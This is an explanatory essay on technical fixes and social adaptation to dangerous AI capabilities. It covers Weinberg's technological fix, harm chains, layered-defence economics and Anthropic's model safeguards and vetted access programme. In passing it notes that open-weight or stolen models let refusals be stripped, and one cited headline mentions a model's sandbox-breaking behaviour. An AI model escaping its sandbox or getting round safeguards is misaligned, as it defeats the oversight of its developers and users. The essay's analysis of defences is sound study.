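# Technical fixes and social adaptation as responses to dangerous AI capabilities

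## What counts as a technical fix and what counts as social adaptation

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model off general release and gave access to firms that write widely used software, so that they could repair the flaws first. Such a repair protects a hospital only after someone there installs it. The hospital technology chiefs interviewed in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* were already planning same-day maintenance windows on systems that clinicians need running, and some of their older platforms will never get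 a repair.

That case contains two kinds of response. A technical fix changes a technology to reduce a risk without depending on many people changing what they do, as rewriting the faulty code does. Social adaptation reduces harm from a capability by changing the conduct, rules, staffing or spending of people and institutions. The hospital's new maintenance window and its spending on people to staff it are both examples.

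Developers could in principle avoid the problem by building models that lack the dangerous capability, but often that capability is also the useful one. A model that finds flaws for engineers to repair is dual-use, because it can also find them for thieves. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) gives an example from biology, where a model that helps design drugs may also help someone make a new pathogen.

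A capability also doesn't stay with the company that first builds it. It spreads to other developers and users, a process called diffusion, partly because costs fall. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020; two years later, another firm claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Capabilities spread faster when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and alter this "open-weight" model, and small teams can cheaply strip out its protections. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama model did online a week after the company began offering the model to researchers on request.

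### The argument for the technological fix

The choice between changing the machine and changing the people is much older than AI. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, gave it its best-known form. Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, asked whether engineers could find "Quick Technological Fixes" for social problems: inventions that would remove a problem without anyone having to change their attitudes, or would at least make it easier to solve. By social engineering he meant the traditional alternative, which is to devise laws, moral teaching, schooling and organisations that alter what people want and so what they do. (In computer security the phrase now means something else, tricking a person into handing over a password or a payment.)

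Weinberg thought that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that society finds unacceptable, so solving it means persuading a great many of them to give up some present gain or pleasure. A technological problem requires far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966), an earlier version of the same speech, also argues that such decisions don't have to be repeated, since a scientist chose once whether to work on the bomb, not again before each experiment. Technical goals are also easier to check, because a hydrogen bomb either explodes or doesn't, whereas nobody can say when a city has been renewed enough.

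Of Weinberg's examples, the intrauterine contraceptive device shows the mechanism best. It reduces the number of times somebody has to be willing, because it requires only one decision, whereas the pill requires one every day and a brief lapse can waste a month of effort. Weinberg did not claim that the device removed the social side of the problem, since a woman still had to accept it, and in some cultures men measured their manliness by the number of their children.

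The other examples vary in quality. Safer cars, an idea he took from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, protect drunk drivers without first getting them to stay sober. Nuclear-powered desalination would bring water to dry coasts without asking anyone to use less, and he had "little doubt" that huge plants would appear within ten to twenty years. He credited the hydrogen bomb with doing more for peace than religious leaders had, because it left people no rational alternative to peace. Among the "really fanciful" fixes, he listed free air conditioners for Black families in Watts, the Los Angeles district where riots had broken out in 1965, on the theory that rioting follows hot weather.

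Weinberg raised the main objections himself. He wrote that technological solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning they hold only until something disturbs them, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His best example of the weakness was the peace that rested on the bomb. He agreed with his critics that implementing a fix requires a social decision, and he conceded that technology "will never replace social engineering". It would give the social engineer more options and, perhaps most importantly, more time.

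Buying time is the part of the argument that applies most directly to AI, and it is roughly what the developer did in April 2026. Weinberg responded to the slowness of social change by looking for a technology that would work faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also starts from the observation that many social processes are slow and can't be sped up at will, but it concludes that racing to build more powerful AI adds to the danger by using up the time that social responses need.

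### How the idea spread, and its critics

Weinberg's letters, which the historian Sean Johnston examines in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), suggest that he was serious about the air conditioners. He proposed them to a White House science adviser two days after the riots ended. Four days later he wrote to the head of the official inquiry with a price of $40 million for some 150,000 homes. No reply survives. He was still lobbying for air-conditioned public housing in the late 1960s. In 1967 he suggested a wall between North and South Vietnam to the Department of Defense, but within about a month he backed away from the idea, calling it "very amateurish".

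The underlying idea also predated Weinberg. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces it to the American technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to take over from politicians. The movement's founder, Howard Scott, liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who kept falling from crowded running boards. Laws, policing and education had not solved the problem, so engineers solved it by building cars without outside platforms. Weinberg gave the idea a catchy name and promoted it heavily. Seven periodicals reprinted his speech over the following year.

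Richard Meier, a chemist turned planner, broadly agreed with Weinberg but made some of the sharpest criticisms of him. Meier had argued in the 1950s that engineers could restate many social problems as technical ones. According to Johnston, when Weinberg proposed giant nuclear complexes to power farming and industry in dry countries, Meier objected that earlier schemes of this sort had been "dismal failures" because they neglected laws, customs, education and management. The Johnson administration did not take up the plan.

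The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer made a more useful distinction in 1975. They argued that safer cars and polio vaccine are sensible fixes because they fit values people already hold, whereas poverty is much less tractable. Weinberg replied that social fixes also have side effects and have gone more badly wrong in the past. The philosopher Arne Naess thought the mistake came earlier, in framing the problem so narrowly that a gadget looked like a reasonable answer. Johnston also objects on democratic grounds that experts and companies define both the problem and the solution, while the people who will live with the result, some of them as losers, may have little say in either.

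Johnston suggests that the idea survived this criticism partly because Weinberg never defined it precisely. Sometimes he meant a stopgap that gave social methods time to work, and sometimes a large system that would make those methods unnecessary. The criticism is strongest against the large systems. Stopgaps hold up reasonably well where Burns and Studer's condition is met, and software repair mostly meets it, since hardly anyone except an attacker wants the flaw to stay. A scammer who imitates a relative's voice on the telephone is a harder case, because there is no faulty part to replace.

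### The parallel with climate policy

Climate policy offers a second pair of terms, mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation reduces the cause of the harm, chiefly by cutting net carbon dioxide emissions, while adaptation reduces the effects of the warming that happens anyway. Bernardi and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They replace mitigation with capability-modifying interventions, which change which AI capabilities developers build or who can use them. By adaptation they mean adjusting other aspects of society to lower the expected harm, taking the capabilities and their spread as given. They cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation, and they think efforts on the most advanced AI systems have focused too heavily on the capabilities themselves.

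Climate economists have long argued over whether mitigation and adaptation compete. *Power Couple?* (2026), an economics paper on AI and renewable energy, summarizes the positions. In the benchmark models the two are substitutes, so cheaper adaptation lowers the value of each avoided tonne of emissions. This leads to the worry about an "adaptation moral hazard", in which the prospect of adapting weakens the will to cut emissions. Broader reviews treat climate policy as a portfolio that includes both. Some adaptation is unavoidable in the near term, but without mitigation the warming can exceed any capacity to adapt.

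Both positions have counterparts in AI. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on models, but they also cite as a benefit that it could let developers publish weights with less resulting harm. That looks like a fair trade-off if the adaptation happens. If a developer publishes first and leaves hospitals and banks to adapt, that is a fairly clear case of moral hazard.

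The parallel with climate change is imperfect. A country that halves its emissions slows warming a little whatever other countries do, but a developer that withholds a model may gain only the months until a competitor trains a similar one. Bernardi and colleagues also acknowledge that AI causes harm far less directly and predictably than carbon dioxide or smoking does. This makes it harder to know what to adapt to.

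### Where a measure acts and what has to change

In climate policy, mitigation acts at the source of a harm and adaptation acts further downstream. Either can involve changing an artefact or changing people's conduct. Building a wind turbine and flying less are both mitigation, while building a sea wall and banning construction in a flood plain are both adaptation. Weinberg's question was about the second distinction, between artefacts and conduct. Discussions of AI often merge the two, treating limits on the model as technical and everything after them as social. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of measure.

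| | An artefact changes | People's conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts on the model or on who can use it** | Trained refusal: the model turns down requests for help with an attack | Vetting of customers: the developer's staff check who is asking before they grant access |
| **Acts downstream of the model** | A patched browser: the flaw is gone, whichever model an attacker uses | A bank's call-back rule: staff ring the customer on a number already on file before they send a large payment |

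Trained refusal is a safeguard, a measure built into or around a model to stop harmful use. A current example of vetting is the verification programme that Anthropic expanded in October 2026, under which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its models' more advanced hacking abilities. The call-back rule changes neither the model nor the telephone. Even if a caller imitates a customer's voice perfectly, the return call goes to the real customer's phone. Bernardi and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which companies let staff reach very sensitive information only with the approval of other employees.

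The patched browser causes confusion because it can be called both a technical fix and adaptation. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can use. Writing one changes an artefact and takes a handful of engineers, so it is a technical fix. Bernardi and colleagues class patching as adaptation because it acts downstream and leaves the AI capability alone. Both labels are right, since the first depends on what the measure changes and the second on where it acts. Cars show the same overlap. Weinberg offered the safer car as a technological fix, and Bernardi and colleagues offer the airbag as a technology that helps society adapt. Their "societal adaptation" is therefore a wider class than social adaptation. It includes patches, tools that detect AI-generated content and backup power for hospitals, along with laws and training, so about half of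 their case for adaptation is not about changing human behaviour.

The difference between the rows matters most to planners once a capability spreads. Training one company's model to refuse gives no protection against a rival's model, and someone who has the weights may be able to remove the refusal training. A patch for a browser flaw keeps working regardless of who built the model that found the flaw.

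Technical fixes and social adaptations tend to differ in how many people must act, and how often. Weinberg's comparison of contraceptives is a fair guide. A browser that updates itself resembles the intrauterine device, since the user agrees only once. Patching at a hospital that must arrange downtime for every repair is closer to taking the pill, because each patch requires a new decision and a single lapse may let an attacker in. The technology chief of one Cleveland hospital group told Becker's Hospital Review that code changes might become nightly. The distinction is only a rough guide to speed, though. Vetting is a social adaptation, but one company can introduce it with its own staff, while a call-back rule works only if every employee who can release a payment follows it.

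Some measures combine a technical fix with social adaptation. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen their orders. The screening software is the technical part, and the requirement to use those suppliers is a rule about conduct. Without that requirement, a buyer could go to a supplier that does not screen.

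Much of the writing on the lower row uses the word "resilience", but in different senses. Bernardi and colleagues use it to mean the capacity to adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more broadly to include the ability to withstand a shock, absorb some of the damage and recover afterwards. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) identifies a tension within the broader meaning between preserving a system as it is and changing it into something else. A hospital that restores its old platform from a backup after an attack is preserving its system; replacing the platform would be a different project with a different budget. There is little evidence so far on how well any of this works against AI risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

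## Tracing how a capability leads to harm and choosing where to act

A hospital choosing between faster patching and better backups needs to know where each would interrupt an attack. Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to work this out by splitting the route from an AI capability to a harm into five steps. Developers build the capability (development), it becomes available to users (diffusion), and somebody uses it in a way that could do harm (use). Any harmful event that follows, such as a break-in, is the initial harm, and the further losses it causes are the impact.

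### The chain in one example

Their running example is spear phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent message tailored to a particular person to get a password or other access. The table follows the example from start to finish. Each measure in the right-hand column acts just before the step beside it, to prevent or weaken that step.

| Step | What happens in the example | Measures that could act there |
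|---|---|---|
| **Development** | A company trains a general-purpose model that can write convincing personal messages | Train the model to refuse harmful requests more often, or make its output easier to identify as AI-generated |
| **Diffusion** | A criminal gets access to the model | Release the model in stages; keep it on the developer's servers and cut off customers who break the rules |
| **Use** | The criminal automates messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance: make staff names and contact details harder to find; create a credible threat of punishment |
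| **Initial harm** | An employee falls for a message and the criminal reaches sensitive files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious messages, let only a few people open the files and only with a colleague's approval |
| **Impact** | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | Remedy: keep false documents among the real ones; make it less attractive for staff with unwritten know-how to work for that state |

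The measures in the first two rows are capability-modifying interventions. Those in the other three are adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues divide into avoidance (making harmful use less likely), defence (stopping it from succeeding) and remedy (reducing the damage if it succeeds). They class punishment as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because the prospect of a sentence discourages people from trying.

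Remedy is the weakest part of this example. Nobody can take back a weapon design once a foreign state has read it, and the false documents help only if the company planted them beforehand. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post that presents the same framework, uses the example of a financial scam instead, where insurance or a compensation scheme can return some or all of the victim's money. Planners can therefore rely more on remedy when the harm is reversible, and have to put more into the earlier steps when it isn't.

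The same events can be divided into steps in several equally valid ways, so Bernardi and colleagues advise choosing one step and working backwards and forwards from it. A company that starts from unauthorised access to its files would list every way it might happen, including phishing and dishonest employees, and then everything an intruder might do next. The company can then see that an approval rule for sensitive files protects against both outsiders and dishonest employees, while a spam filter protects only against outsiders.

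The exercise needs repeating as models change, and Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps for doing so:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or makes worse.
2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Carry out the appropriate responses and measure how well they work, which leads back to the first step.

A company applying the cycle to phishing might start by reviewing developers' tests of what a new model can write and reports of recent attacks. It would then compare responses such as staff training and an approval rule, introduce one, and count how many test messages still fool people. It helps to start early, as DARPA and ARPA-H, two US government research agencies, did when they invested in protecting infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws.

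Good plans tend to stall at the third step. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. They give three reasons a known response may not happen: the people who must act don't share an understanding of it, their institutions lack the money or skill, or several countries have to coordinate. AI makes this harder because new problems may arrive faster than institutions can deal with the old ones.

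### How measures combine

Bernardi and colleagues offer their framework as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim about which measures are worth buying. For that a planner needs numbers, even rough ones. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts in a year, 10 per cent of them succeed, and each success costs $5 million:

expected loss = 100 × 0.10 × $5 million = $50 million

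Avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence lowers the success rate, and remedy lowers the cost of each success. Limits on the model can lower the number of attempts or make them less convincing. Halving any one factor saves $25 million. Halving a second saves only $12.5 million more, and halving the third saves another $6.25 million, because each measure reduces only the loss that remains after the others. A planner who estimated the three savings separately and added them up would get $75 million, more than the entire $50 million loss.

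On these figures, a second measure costing $15 million isn't worth buying if the first one works. But safeguards get bypassed, staff forget their training, and backups turn out to be corrupt. Suppose each measure has a one-in-five chance of doing nothing and otherwise halves its factor.

| Measures in place | Expected loss | Chance that none of them works |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | – |
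| One | $30 million | 20% |
| Two, with unrelated failures | $18 million | 4% |
| Two that always fail together | $20 million | 20% |

The second measure still saves about $12 million on average, so unreliability alone hasn't made it a bargain. Its main value is that it cuts the chance of having no working protection from 20 per cent to 4 (right-hand column). That matters a lot if an unprotected year could bankrupt a hospital or, in the biological case, start an epidemic. When the two measures always fail together, the average loss rises only from $18 million to $20 million, so a planner who looked only at expected losses would hardly notice that the chance of having no protection is back at 20 per cent.

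Measures fail together when they depend on the same thing. Staff training and a tool that flags suspicious emails both depend on the message looking wrong, so a model that writes flawless messages weakens both, but not an approval rule, which doesn't depend on how the message reads. Similarly, someone who steals a model's weights gets around the developer's refusals, filters and account checks all at once. Those three layers may protect little more than one would, and a planner would usually gain more from a layer further down the chain.

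Some measures also increase each other's benefit. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, notes that protective efforts can be substitutes, where one lowers the benefit of another, or complements, where one raises it. The halvings above are substitutes. A patch and the staff time to install it are complements, because either is useless without the other. Funding the engineers who write patches but not the people who install them therefore achieves less than the arithmetic of halving suggests.

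Diffusion can outweigh these reductions. If a cheap model lets attackers make 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the expected loss rises to $500 million, and halving all three factors still leaves $62.5 million, more than the original loss. Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent, which is optimistic. Attackers who meet better defences may send more messages or choose richer victims, and people who feel protected may take less care.

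### Reducing the chance of a loss or its size

Economists have studied a version of this choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. *Prevention and precaution* (Courbage, Rey and Treich) gives stronger locks as an example of self-protection and sprinklers as an example of self-insurance. Good brakes do both, since they prevent some crashes and make others less severe. Of the responses Bernardi and colleagues describe, avoidance and defence are mostly self-protection, and remedy is self-insurance. The distinction also applies to countries, and *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) treats self-protection and self-insurance as things countries do for their security.

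In the basic model a person has wealth *w* and faces a loss *L* with probability *p*. The function *u* gives the value the person places on each level of wealth. Someone who spends *x* on self-protection chooses *x* to maximise

p(x) · u(w − x − L) + (1 − p(x)) · u(w − x)

and someone who spends *y* on self-insurance chooses *y* to maximise

p · u(w − y − L(y)) + (1 − p) · u(w − y)

The first term in each line represents the bad outcome. Spending on self-protection makes that outcome less likely but slightly worse, because the money is gone and the full loss still occurs. Spending on self-insurance makes the bad outcome milder.

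In another invented example, a hospital faces a 10 per cent chance of a $5 million loss, an expected loss of $500,000, and can spend $200,000 to halve either the chance or the loss. Both options reduce its expected cost, including the spending, to $450,000. But the worst case would cost the hospital $5.2 million if it had halved the chance, and $2.7 million if it had halved the loss. This difference is the intuition behind a result that Courbage and colleagues report, that in the standard model more risk-averse people always buy more self-insurance but don't always buy more self-protection.

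The result seems to favour backups over locks for any cautious organisation, provided the backups work. Courbage and colleagues also describe research in which self-insurance may fail, and in that case the link with risk aversion no longer holds. Someone who buys a device that fails pays for it and still suffers the whole loss, and usually discovers the failure only when the loss occurs. A hospital that has never tried to restore its records from backup runs this risk, and its worst case could be $5.2 million instead of the $2.7 million it planned for. Practice restorations take staff time, but they are the obvious way to find out beforehand whether the backups work. Bernardi and colleagues recommend similar practice for cities, through drills for restarting a power grid.

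Ehrlich and Becker also asked how these choices interact with insurance bought from a company. They found that it substitutes for self-insurance, since both reduce the impact of a loss. More surprisingly, they found that it can increase self-protection, leading people to do more to prevent a loss. A derivation on the blog Healthcare Economist explains when this happens. At a fair price, having one more dollar after a loss costs p/(1 − p) dollars if no loss occurs, where *p* is the probability of a loss. Cutting *p* from 10 per cent to 5 lowers that price from about 11 cents to about 5, which rewards policyholders for prevention if the insurer can see their effort. If the insurer can't see it, the reward disappears and insurance tends to weaken prevention. Compensation for victims of AI-assisted fraud could weaken defence in the same way if the banks or customers who could have prevented the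 fraud pay nothing when it succeeds.

### Tests for whether a technical fix can carry the load

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules in *Nature* in 2008 for judging which problems a technical fix can solve. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, an account from Sarewitz's university, they contrasted vaccination with teaching children to read. Vaccines have brought great progress even through what the two called a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health system. Teaching reading has also been studied extensively, but no single method has stayed dominant, and there is no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century.

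Their first rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution. The second is that people must be able to judge its effects by fairly unambiguous criteria. The third is that research helps most when it improves an existing standardised technical core. Vaccines meet all three. They act on nearly all the variables that matter for preventing a disease, their benefit is hard to dispute, and researchers have had a working core to improve for more than two centuries.

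A software patch also does well by these criteria. It removes the particular flaw that an attack depends on, and engineers can check the result by running the same attack against the repaired program. Software makers already have working routines for writing, testing and distributing updates, so a better tool for finding flaws improves an existing process. But a patch fixes only that flaw, and only on machines where someone has installed it, so a hospital with a dozen other flaws in its software is still vulnerable.

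AI-made persuasion is much less suited to a technical fix, and in that respect it looks more like reading than vaccination. Engineers can build tools that detect AI-generated content, or attach provenance records that show where a photograph came from and who edited it. But people don't believe a falsehood because a machine wrote it. Lies written by people can mislead just as well, and accurate text from a model doesn't mislead anyone, so even a perfect detector would miss much of the problem. Success is also hard to measure. In their election example, Bernardi and colleagues define the initial harm as voters holding false views that they would not otherwise hold, and they include voters manipulated into weighing candidates differently from how their "authentic selves" would. No test can settle that the way rerunning an attack settles whether a patch works. Engineers can improve the technical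 core, but it only establishes where content came from.

Provenance records can still help with one part of the larger problem. When a politician dismisses a recording as an AI fake, a broadcaster could use them to confirm that it is genuine. A technical fix has a better chance here because whether a recording is genuine is a narrower question with a clear answer.

Defining a problem narrowly can also hide most of it. *The social nature of technology fixes* (Hight and Norbisrath, 2021) describes a copper smelter in Montana whose smoke was poisoning cattle with arsenic. In 1923 its owner, the Anaconda company, installed a device that cut arsenic emissions to about a third of their earlier level. Anaconda sold some of the captured arsenic to makers of insecticide, which spread it on farmland elsewhere. When the plant closed in 1981, more than 250,000 cubic yards of arsenic-laden dust remained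 on the site, and in 1987 the US government relocated the residents of a nearby community. The device partly succeeded in reducing emissions from the chimney, but it did far less to reduce harm to people because the arsenic had mostly moved. A planner should therefore state the problem as the harm at the end of the chain before applying the cause-and-effect rule.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that meeting the rules doesn't guarantee progress, because technical change is too uncertain, and that failing them doesn't rule it out. For example, Alessandro Volta invented the battery with no body of theory to draw on and no standard device to improve. They recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising options. Experts score each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a zero on any rule eliminates it, whatever its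 other scores. A detector of AI-written text might score well as engineering but close to zero on how directly it addresses false belief.

Even careful users of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for technological fixes can reach contentious answers. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* reports that Sarewitz and Nelson applied the rules to climate change and concluded that research should focus on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. The rules also leave out side effects and the views of the people affected, both of which Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* adds. Those views matter partly for practical reasons. For example, hospital staff would probably know before the engineers did that a strict email filter would block messages from laboratories.

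### Protection that works by itself and protection people must use

Injury prevention specialists fill part of this gap by distinguishing passive from active protection. Passive protection, such as an airbag, works without any action by the person at risk, while active protection works only if the person does something each time, such as fastening a seat belt. With this distinction, as with Weinberg's comparison of contraceptives, a planner can ask how often any measure requires the person at risk to remember to act.

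The effect of active protection is its strength multiplied by how often people use it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a belt halves the wearer's risk of death and an airbag alone cuts everyone's risk by a quarter. If people who wear belts crash as often as people who don't, belts save more lives than airbags only when more than half of all occupants wear them. So passive protection isn't always better, and when an active measure is much stronger, laws or reminders that raise its use can be worth more than another automatic device.

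The history of road safety supports combining technical measures with changes in behaviour. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* reports that road deaths rose with the number of vehicles during the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts contributed to the fall, as did crumple zones and airbags, which work without the driver doing anything. Speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving also contributed, by changing what drivers do. National totals can't show how much each measure contributed. Pedestrian deaths give a slightly clearer indication, because seat belts and airbags don't protect people on foot. Bernardi and colleagues attribute part of the fall in pedestrian deaths to speed limits and road safety campaigns.

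Medicine shows how quickly people can give up on active protection. Hight and Norbisrath discuss a very low-carbohydrate diet for children whose epilepsy drugs don't work. In one account of the results, about 30 per cent of the children who started the diet had more than 90 per cent fewer seizures a year later. But 40 to 50 per cent stopped within six months because the diet was too difficult or didn't help enough. The figures don't separate those two reasons, so some of the families who stopped may have judged correctly that the diet wasn't working. Still, these parents had an unusually strong motive to persist, much stronger than an office worker's motive to examine every email carefully on a busy afternoon.

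A filter that removes phishing messages before anyone sees them is a passive measure, while training staff to spot them is an active one. But a measure that is passive for one person is often active for another, who in this case has to buy, configure and update the filter. Moving the work to fewer people usually helps, since a hospital can supervise three administrators more easily than 3,000 employees, but a lapse by one of the three then exposes everyone.

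### Whether the best, the total or the weakest effort decides

How much such a lapse matters depends on how people's efforts add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main possibilities in 1983. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall on their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's safety depends on the resident who builds least. He called this the weakest-link case. In the best-shot case only the greatest effort counts, as when several people shoot at an incoming missile and one hit is enough. The ordinary case in economics lies between them, with the total effort deciding the outcome. In symbols, if x₁ to xₙ are the efforts, the protection everyone gets is

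weakest link: min(x₁, …, xₙ)

total effort: x₁ + … + xₙ

best shot: max(x₁, …, xₙ)

All three occur in responses to AI-assisted hacking. Fixing a flaw in a widely used browser is close to best shot, because one competent team can write the patch for everyone. Sharing reports of new scams is closer to total effort, because each report adds something. Hospitals on a shared network are a weakest-link case if an intruder who gets into one can reach the rest.

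Hirshleifer found that free riding, where people leave the work to others, is worst in best-shot cases and much milder in weakest-link ones, because an islander who skimps on the sea wall gets flooded too. In 2004 Hal Varian, also an economist, applied the three cases to the reliability of computer systems and let the parties differ in what they gain and what effort costs them. With total effort or best shot, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work, and the others free ride. With a weakest link, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection for everyone. A wealthy teaching hospital may therefore be only as safe as a small clinic on the same network with one part-time technician. Spending more on its own systems may not help the hospital, but paying for the clinic's technician might.

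Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) reach the related conclusion that insured people who can suffer "contamination" from others invest too little in self-protection if they can't coordinate, because part of the benefit goes to their neighbours. Deductibles, which leave the first part of a loss with the policyholder, only partly correct this.

In weakest-link cases, each participant also has to be more reliable as the number of participants grows. Suppose each of 100 hospitals is 99 per cent likely to comply with a security rule, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, each hospital would have to be about 99.9 per cent likely to comply.

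Independence matters here as it did with layers, although it works differently. If all the hospitals use the same contractor, they may succeed or fail together. The chance that all comply could then be as high as 99 per cent, but in the remaining 1 per cent every hospital lapses at once. On average, one hospital in the hundred fails either way. A planner who chooses the shared contractor accepts a small chance of a very large failure in exchange for fewer small ones, which is reasonable only if somebody has prepared for the large one.

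A hospital group can sometimes separate its networks so that an intruder at one site can't reach the others. Damage then depends on how many hospitals lapse, rather than on whether any of them does. If each of 100 hospitals independently has a 99 per cent chance of complying, the group would expect about one exposed hospital, instead of facing a 63 per cent chance that all 100 are exposed.

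## Changing the model or limiting who can use it

A developer can restrict a model for every user at once, whereas securing a hundred hospitals requires work at each one. That makes the model an attractive place to intervene, at least while few companies have the capability. Two releases from June 2026 show most of the methods for doing so. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic launched one model in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers.

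### Restrictions in and around the model

Before training, a developer can remove dangerous material from the text the model will learn from. This works better for facts than for skills. A developer can leave out a paper on making a pathogen more infectious, but the skill of finding software flaws develops from reading code, which many customers pay for models to do. Some skills also appear without anyone aiming for them. Anthropic's Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this. Filtering out material also takes away useful knowledge, since a model that has read little virology is less help to a vaccine researcher. A developer who finds that the filter removed too much may have to repeat an expensive training run.

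In refusal training, which comes later, the developer gives the model examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This doesn't require a second system, and the model can take the whole conversation into account. But it often has no other information, so it may be unable to tell a thief from a security engineer who makes the same request.

Developers therefore add classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request or answer, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead and the user gets a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning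 ability to complete the high-risk requests. A classifier has to run alongside every conversation, but the developer can retrain it in weeks without changing the main model.

Monitoring can catch misuse that checks on single requests miss, such as a harmful project spread over many ordinary-looking requests. It requires records, and Anthropic made business customers accept 30-day storage of their traffic on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that this had "real costs" with customers. In September the company offered an alternative, described in its *Made with Fable 5.1*, in which customers will keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. This is better for privacy, but it probably works less well when the customer is misusing the model.

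### Staged release and vetted access

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and limit who can use it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April, and by early June it had expanded access from about 50 partner organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. It used the interval to build safeguards, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams.

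Staged release makes defenders outside the first group wait for access. Chris Boehm, of the security firm Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". His point is strongest for firms that write their own software and weaker for those that mostly run products made by one of the 200, because they benefit from their suppliers' fixes.

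Vetting replaces the fixed list with an application. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each of the programme's three tiers allows.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Access** | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
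| **Red Team Access** | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, and writing the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| **Specialized Access** | Authorised attacks that test critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants must provide more evidence for higher tiers of access. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and other controls. A testing firm must also show an industry accreditation or similar proof. A smaller firm without one can offer a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a document from a recent client. Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government. Some uses are prohibited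 in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

These rules exclude some competent people. A testing firm founded six months ago by two good engineers may have none of the required proofs. Approved firms need separate permission to use the model on clients' systems, and they may still be blocked from work that their tier allows. Vetting establishes who someone is and what their employer does, which is only indirect evidence of what they will do with the model. A thief who takes over an approved account gets its access, which is presumably why the programme requires strong login checks and short-lived access keys.

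Developers can sometimes vet the task instead of the person. Anthropic sells a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that customers on the Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2, the November version, through this product without joining the verification programme. They get help repairing their code, but they can't use the model as a general-purpose hacking assistant.

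### The use-misuse trade-off

A restriction that stops attackers also stops defenders, students and scientists whose requests look similar. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that saw only the early steps of such a project could reasonably flag it as work on a poison.

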